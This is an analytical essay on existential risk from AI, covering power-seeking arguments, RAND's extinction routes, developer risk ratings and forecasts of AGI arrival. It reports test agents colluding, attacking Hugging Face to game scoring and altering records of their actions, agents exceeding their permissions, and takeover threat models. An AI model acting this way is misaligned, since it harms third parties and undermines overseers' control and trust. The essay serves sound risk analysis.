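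The evidence from training is mixed. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded for having few *visibly* dry ones, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that these systems were very simple and that language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

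That is reassuring about the model's understanding, but it is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act if it could gain real power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that alarming answers are also weak evidence, since language models may give them only because their training data contains similar text. The review found the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence at the time weak.

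Tarsney defends part of the argument. He proves that some positions give an agent more power in a sense that makes a randomly chosen goal more likely to favour them. But he also proves that no such ranking covers every pair of positions, because which of two positions is more powerful can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose that, with ten possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to get something it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because the first gives that outcome only an 11% chance.

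This problem largely disappears when an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that nearly every goal gives an agent reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the attempt would greatly set back its goal. The argument supports much weaker predictions in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for total control.

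Tarsney's result suggests another reason why risk could rise steeply with capability. Suppose an agent values its present situation at 0.6, total control at 1 and a failed attempt to take control at 0. It should expect to gain from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 60%. It would therefore cooperate at 10% and try to take over at 90%, even though its goals had not changed. Good behaviour by a weak system would then be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. The example assumes that the agent has no objection to seizing power as such, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

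### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, think a superintelligence would meet all the conditions. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building one with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with training. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Evolution favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to differ from what it was trained for in similarly strange ways. They argue that very few of its possible goals would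 be best served by a world full of healthy, free humans, since people use resources and could interfere, for instance by building a rival system.

Soares told CNN, in a story Scripps News ran in September 2026, that such a system would not have to be malevolent. He said that if its goal was easier to achieve with more computers, and it had no reason to preserve a habitat for humans, it would by default make the world uninhabitable for them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity would get no second try, because nobody would survive to learn from the failure as engineers usually do.

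They do not claim to know how the superintelligence would win. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. This is a fair answer to people who demand a detailed plan, but chess players start with equal pieces, and even the best program loses if it starts with too few. An escaped AI system might begin with no factories, army or legal rights, while its opponents had all of them. Soares answers that the system he fears could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons, or even more advanced technology.

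The argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be safe by default than as a case for near certainty. Someone who gave each of five steps a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a 59% chance. To get above 95%, they would have to be about 99% sure of every step, including claims about machines that nobody has been able to study. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same story that it must be possible to disprove scientific claims.

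### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In their report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis, Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this using three dangers that people often see as existential.

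| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All existing nuclear weapons | Probably not | There are too few warheads to target everyone or irradiate all usable farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | A combination could probably be nearly 100% lethal, but isolated communities would still have to die |
| More carbon dioxide | No | People could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles |
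| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | They could leave nowhere habitable, but production would have to escape international monitoring |

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not meet the team's standard for extinction, because it would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even so, the pathogen and greenhouse-gas scenarios count against the team's original hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it.

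Vermeer lists four requirements for a successful attempt: an objective to cause extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what is going on, and the ability to continue without humans. The last is necessary because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger. He prefers measures that would help in any case, such as fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and AI safety research.

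The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, mainly objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of its population of 9 million. An AI system that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace, so the number of people it could kill in one attack matters much less. The reply also criticises the RAND team for examining only three routes to extinction, when a superintelligence might find one that nobody has considered.

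The point about control is good, so we can learn little about disempowerment from RAND's findings. The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it, while an AI system would need its own way to hold a country after the surrender. A commenter also doubted that losing control would make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The Observatory responded that whoever controls a population can order some people to act against others, as happened in many genocides. That explains how a takeover might lead to extinction, but not how an AI system would succeed in taking over.

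### Limits outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that greater intelligence would give an AI system the power to take over. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that people and organisations will keep most control, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with and controlling AI systems.

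In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that deployment depends on organisations, laws and habits that change slowly. Many of the limits on a system's power therefore lie outside the system. A model does not gain permission to run an airport or a laboratory by rewriting its own code, so they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They also think that controlling AI systems is not particularly hard and does not require giving them the right goals first. If they are right, a system with a dangerous goal would still lack the means to end or disempower humanity, and people could still correct it.

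Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass humans at everything that brings power. They predict it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes from tools as well as biology, and that better AI also improves the people who use it. That improvement helps only if the people using AI can still judge and overrule what it produces.

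*AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual. Even if the effects arrive slowly at first, that does not show that they will stay slow or that AI will keep resembling earlier inventions. The original claim is also somewhat ambiguous, because Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power are *and should be* external, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. Companies under pressure from competitors might give AI systems the access that the prescription says to withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

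Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, raised a more practical objection in the CNN story. Designing a dangerous organism on a computer is very different from making one, which requires the right order of steps, temperature and surroundings, and one mistake can ruin the work. If a good design were enough, he argued, developing new drugs would be easy. Information about chemical weapons is public, yet such weapons are rare because governments police the materials and supply chains. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and said legislation needs a chain of physical evidence.

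Supporters of the large estimates reply that an AI system could get people or machines to do physical work for it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, said that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much more strategic system could trick someone into doing the lab work. Soares suggested that a system might use an automated laboratory instead of a human helper. He also worried that robots could build factories and more robots until people could no longer switch the machines off.

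Larsen's reply shows that lacking a body is not much of an obstacle in itself, since people can act for a system. But it does not answer Xing's point that the work often fails even when skilled people do it willingly. A system could keep trying, but each failed attempt would take time and materials and give people another chance to notice. Soares's reply avoids more of these obstacles, but it depends on laboratories and factories that can run without people. Xing's evidence comes from a world where humans still do most of this work, so it will become less reassuring if they hand the work to machines.

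## Judging the risk from today's systems

Even researchers who expect future AI to be very dangerous generally see little existential risk in today's systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. That conclusion is easy to defend for narrow systems, but for general-purpose agents it depends on tests, monitoring and a good deal of judgement. In August 2026, the AI developer Anthropic raised its rating of the risk after a series of incidents.

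### Narrow systems

A faulty facial-recognition match can put an innocent person in jail, and a government can use the same software to track its opponents. Errors in a program that screens benefit claims can leave families in debt, and a driving system that fails to recognise a pedestrian can kill. Some of these harms are irreversible for the victims. But a facial-recognition system does not make plans, so it will not try to get around a court ban. People can switch it off, compensate the victims and write better rules, although they may be slow to do so.

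Using a flawed system widely increases the harm but doesn't make it harder to stop. If the same flaw in medical software killed 50 patients in each of 10,000 hospitals before anyone noticed, 500,000 people would die. That would be one of the worst accidents in history, but less than a thousandth of the 800 million deaths that count as a global catastrophe, and hospitals could still remove the software.

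A narrow system could contribute to an existential catastrophe if people connected it to something far more powerful, such as a nuclear arsenal or a government. A false alarm from a missile-warning system could start a nuclear war, and automated surveillance could help a dictatorship last indefinitely. Ord's table would probably include the first risk under nuclear war and the second under other human-made risks, so narrow systems add very little to his figure for AI.

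### How a developer judges its own models

Today's general systems can write software, use tools and work on a task for hours, so it takes much more evidence to show that they are safe. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that build them. With each release, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests.

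Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, treats a misaligned system as a serious concern if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. Anthropic's worry is that such a system could take actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". It thinks this concern applies to Opus 5.

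This worry covers more than a model attacking people directly. A model that helps to build its successor might plant a flaw in the successor's training or quietly do poor work on safety research, and the damage might appear only years later. Anthropic is therefore judging both what today's models could do by themselves and how much they could add to a future catastrophe.

The risk from one of today's models depends on whether it could do serious harm unnoticed, whether it would try, and whether anyone would stop it.

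*Capability.* In two Anthropic tests of how well models can evade safeguards, Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models but less often than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable model. Anthropic also asked models to run a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run, after abandoning part of the goal. In another, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. A model like that would struggle to carry out a secret plan lasting months. But Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, so this limit may not last long.

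Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. These attempts seemed aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no malicious actions or attempts to escape oversight. Even at this low rate, a million responses could contain nearly 100 such attempts.

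Monitoring, restricted test environments and human review of code all limit what a misaligned model could achieve. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that these safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour more generally. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's other claim that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely.

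Some invented numbers show how these judgements combine. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 10% chance that such a model could act on it unnoticed, and a 30% chance that the remaining safeguards then fail:

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.06%

If developers build a model that is much better at concealment, the second figure might rise to 80%. The others would probably rise too, because the same skill would help the model pass tests of its goals and defeat the safeguards. If they rise to 5% and 60%, the risk is 2.4%, or 40 times higher. A low rating for one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the risk from the next.

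A better-behaved model can also be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest in terms of alignment. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, but people trust it with work in which each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as high.

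One weakness of the Opus 5 assessment is that it relies heavily on earlier ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 did not raise the risk because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, and behaved no worse. That reasoning is sensible if the earlier assessments were right, but if Anthropic missed something in them, it probably missed it in the Opus 5 assessment too.

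Some of the tests have also become too easy for the models. Anthropic used to give models a set of research tasks, assuming that any model that failed could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two, so the company now learns little from whether a model passes or fails. It relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model cannot replace them, and on internal measures of research speed that it publishes only in part. This evidence is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

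### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" but said it was higher than before. It gave Opus 5 the same rating in July.

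In August, Anthropic changed the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic explained in its 1 September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the incidents had made it less certain about the risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the "low" rating.

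The new rating therefore came before Opus 5.5 and largely reflected a changed view of how models behave. The incidents showed that the earlier evidence was less reassuring than it had seemed. Risk assessments should be revised when new evidence appears, but this also means that a published rating can be too optimistic for some time before anyone finds out.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low". It is hard to say how large the change was, because neither term is a probability. Someone who read only the summary had no figure that would have revealed the mistake.

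### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This level is defined in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. It is reserved for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

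The rating is evidence that an AI system can have a powerful means of acting in the world. Someone who misused the model could do great damage, and so could the model itself if it acted outside its instructions. But a model could deserve both this "Critical" rating and Anthropic's "low", because the first describes ability in one field and the second describes the chance of catastrophic harm given the model's tendencies and safeguards. Breaking into a computer network does not require a goal that conflicts with human survival, and it does not allow a system to keep what it has taken or to continue running without people.

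### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious publicly documented incident happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI invited three people to investigate: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

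Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could pass anyway. Stealing the answers seemed a less important motive. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

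Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had apparently never added that check. The agents were organised enough to run large joint projects, but they devoted much of this effort to getting around a check that did not exist.

The findings about scale are stronger than those about motive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of why it acted.

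Anthropic reported cybersecurity incidents involving its own systems on 30 July and 9 September. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes further cases in which Claude went beyond its permissions. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

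These events are good evidence that today's agents sometimes treat a rule as an obstacle to finishing a task. They also show that agents may hide what they have done when that seems useful, and that many copies can cooperate without permission. A safeguard that relies on a single agent being unable to do much harm is weaker than it looks if hundreds can pool their work.

They provide little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. Transformer reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that similar behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview reflected attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means. An agent pursuing a passing score has no obvious reason to continue once the test is over. Activity in the July incident fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended.

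However, Russell's imaginary cancer-curing system was also just trying to complete its task. An agent with the same disregard for limits could do far more damage with a larger task and greater abilities. More capable models might instead understand better what people want and break fewer rules. The evidence so far is mixed. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures but got around restrictions about as often.

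The absence of a disaster so far also offers little reassurance. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that alignment methods are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the risk can keep rising until something goes wrong. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the annual risk of disaster is 0.1% or 5%. A safe year is almost as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one, so it should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 51%. They would need many safe years to become confident, and the systems would have changed by then.

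### Hubinger's two statements

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a clear example of how much estimates for present and future systems can differ. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Financial Express notes that this was his personal view and that Anthropic has not adopted it as a forecast.

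Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to the British radio station Gaydio. He feared that AI systems would use their abilities to build smarter successors and eventually a superintelligence, which he said was happening faster than expected. He added that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning one.

The two statements are consistent because they concern different systems. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade would put the chance of extinction this year at about 1%. Few people would call that low, so Hubinger presumably expects most of the danger to come later. Even if he gave today's models a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, they would account for less than 1% of his total.

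He co-wrote the internal review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report, so he was well placed to make the first judgement. But knowing today's models does not make him equally reliable about superintelligence. The larger figure also depends on how soon such a system arrives and what it would do, and nobody can test either yet.

Other researchers see a smaller gap. Paul Christiano, who once put the chance of irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI at 46%, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He may mean systems that are about to arrive, not ones already in use. If so, he could agree with Hubinger's low rating of present models but expect it to be out of date soon.

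### What would change the judgement

The distinction between present and future systems would weaken if the reasons for rating the risk from today's systems as low no longer held. Ordinary use could provide some of the relevant evidence, but some would require deliberate tests.

| Reason to think the risk is low now | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Monitors would probably notice serious sabotage | Models regularly complete harmful tasks unnoticed in tests, or staff discover past sabotage that monitoring missed |
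| Rule-breaking serves the assigned task | Agents pursue the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks |
| Operators can stop the agents | Copies keep running or spread after people try to shut them down |
| People still lead AI research | AI causes a lasting doubling in the pace of AI progress, or can replace senior researchers |
| Models behave in tests as they do in real use | Models behave worse when they show no sign of recognising a test |

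The last row affects all the others. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it found that the model recognised tests more often than the company would like, though less often than some other recent models. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have changed its overall conclusions, partly because it had used realistic test environments and its own code. In its August risk report, the company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also lists the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, in which case the warning signs in the table could come too late.

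It is also uncertain whether anyone would report such signs, because developers largely assess themselves. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in releasing its models. Outside reviewers have sometimes been unconvinced. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This criticism does not show that the risk was high.

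Outside reviewers also depend on the companies for access. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced plans to give independent evaluators more access.

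## Estimating the chance that far more capable systems are built

If most of the danger lies in systems that nobody has built, an estimate of it has to begin with the chance that somebody builds them. Toby Ord's one in ten for AI makes this step explicit, with "arrival" meaning the creation of something more intelligent than humanity within a century:

P(catastrophe from AI) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

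Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he based the 50% partly on his own knowledge of the field and partly on surveys, in which both AI experts and the public gave about the same figure. He thought anyone with a wildly different number had to explain why. The agreement between the two groups provides less support than it seems to, because neither has a record of correctly predicting when such inventions will arrive, and the public presumably gets many of its impressions from the experts. Ord supported the 20% by pointing out that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult.

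If we hold the risk from far more capable systems at 20% once they are built, the total risk depends only on the chance that they are built. A 10% chance gives a total risk of 2%, a 50% chance gives 10%, and an 80% chance gives 16%. Certainty would give 20%, so new evidence about whether they will be built can at most double Ord's estimate of 10%, but could also reduce it to almost nothing.

Ord said that 2% is not that different from his 10%, since it takes little evidence to move such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five. But people can reach 2% in very different ways. One person might agree with Ord about how dangerous far more capable systems would be, but see only a 10% chance that they are built. Another might accept his 50% chance that they are built, but put the risk at 4% if they are. A breakthrough in AI should alarm the first person much more than the second.

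### Why an early arrival may be more dangerous

The formula treats arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2100 as equally dangerous, but Ord no longer describes them that way. In a conversation with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he said the world needs to hedge against an early arrival because it would be least prepared then. Researchers would have had less time to learn how to control the systems, and governments would have had less time to agree on limits.

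Here is how that could change the total. The risks and arrival chances are invented.

| Arrival | Risk given arrival then | Late forecast | Early forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 2035 to 2060 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| After 2060, within the century | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Chance of arrival** | | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Total risk** | | **13%** | **19%** |

Both forecasts give an 80% chance that far more capable systems will be built this century, but the one with earlier arrival implies almost 50% more risk, a difference that a single figure for the century doesn't show.

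Whether delay improves safety, however, depends on what people do with the extra time. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence, but he accepts that one could backfire if computing power accumulated in the meantime, or if many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended.

### The dates that AI researchers give

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have a 50% chance of existing. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) gives the results, including those of the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

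| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI a very high bar, because machines must beat human workers on both quality and cost at every task, including physical work. The definition makes one thing easier, since it concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone has put them to work. In 2023, AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the date leaves out the chance that a war or a ban stops the research.

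Every revision has brought the date closer, and the largest came in the survey after the release of ChatGPT. Good forecasters should not keep revising in a predictable direction, so researchers may be reacting too slowly to progress. But there have been only three revisions, and the news may have been surprising each time. The researchers gave their latest answers in December 2024, before the models and incidents of 2026.

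When AI Impacts asked about jobs in the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could automate all occupations by 2098, 56 years after their date for HLMI. This gap is hard to make sense of, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job.

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so individual researchers were not necessarily contradicting themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported an even larger gap that year, with 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations. The researchers who ran the latest survey say the cause is unclear, although differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think about the general trend in AI, while "all occupations"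 brings to mind surgeons, plumbers and other jobs that look hard to automate.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap as evidence of how strongly wording affects such surveys, but adds to the confusion by describing HLMI as machines that do *most* professions as well as a typical human. A long gap would be unsurprising under that definition, but it is puzzling under the one AI Impacts used.

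The gap between the two dates has a limited effect on a risk estimate for the whole century. The 2098 date supports roughly the one in two chance that Ord used in 2020. The 2042 date supports a higher chance, but even certainty would only double his result. The wording matters far more for an estimate covering the next 20 years, because the 2042 date makes arrival in that period about as likely as not, while the 2098 date makes it look unlikely.

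### The dates that forecasters give

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters surveyed monthly about AI. In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

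People who quote "AGI by 2050" from this survey leave out the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives the experts an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians being multiplied may come from different people.

The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. It does not need to do physical work or surpass the very best people. Multiplying the panel's 80% by Ord's 20% risk given arrival gives 16%, but Ord's figure was for something more intelligent than humanity, and might be too high for a system that only just met this definition.

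The same panel also answered a question closer to what Ord had in mind. The experts gave, on average, an 11% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be comparable to the rise of humans, and the superforecasters gave 8.5%.

Ord now tells Wiblin that his median date for "transformative AI" is 2038, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the pace of science and technology. In 2020 he gave a one in two chance for the whole century, and he now gives the same chance for the next 12 years. The definitions differ somewhat, but his chance for the century must now be well above 50%. His one in ten estimate of existential risk from AI is therefore out of date, unless he has also lowered his estimate of the risk if such systems arrive.

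Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers in an October online poll by the news site Cybernews said AGI exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A poll this small is weak evidence of the field's views, but it shows why a predicted date for AGI is useless without a definition.

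### What the measurements show

Forecasts of when far more capable systems will arrive rest largely on how fast present systems are improving. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best result was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave began on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened.

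The experts gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the Mythos result. At only one doubling a year, a model would reach it in the autumn of 2027. The experts' date therefore looks late, unless progress slows sharply.

A system that succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people eight hours would still be far from able to outmanoeuvre governments. It would complete a project of five such tasks in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%), unless it could notice and repair its mistakes. METR's figure also covers only software, where AI is strong and success is relatively easy to check.

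*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. Experienced workers evaluated AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI models will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

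Mertens and colleagues found that performance mostly rose steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. This is mildly reassuring about the risk if far more capable systems are built, because steady progress gives people time to notice and respond. But their projection is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", and they chose tasks that language models could attempt. A system can do acceptable office work without being able to run a research programme or plan a takeover.

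### Whether AI research will speed itself up

Progress could outpace all these trends if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, because better systems would do better research and so produce still better systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

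One reason for the disagreement is that AI may speed up only some of the work. For example, 80% of the time on a six-year project might go on tasks that AI can do ten times faster, such as writing code, and 20% on waiting for experiments. With AI, the project would take 28% as long (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10), or about 20 months. If waiting took up half the time, the project would take 55% as long, or 3.3 years.

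Faster AI progress becomes an explosion only if each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. If the first takes 12 months and every later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …). If improvements instead become harder to find as quickly as the tools get better, every generation takes 12 months. Nobody has yet seen AI systems do enough of the research to show which pattern is closer to the truth.

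The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether, over the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose only to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month. The report calls the evidence so far mixed, and notes that researchers work with ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new method helped. That may be why Anthropic's staff found that Claude Opus 5 could not replace them, despite its high scores on research tasks.

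Ord thinks self-improvement will probably produce a temporary acceleration rather than an explosion, though he finds an explosion credible. He told Wiblin that much depends on what AI research requires. If it mostly involves making small changes and keeping the ones that work, current models may be able to do it. If it requires rare new ideas, such as the original proposal to build AI from networks of simple connected units, he does not think current models have shown they can do it.

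### The case for a late arrival, or none

Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of catastrophe at effectively zero, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that such models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making them larger will not fix this. If they are right, forecasts that extend present trends will give dates for far more capable systems that are too early.

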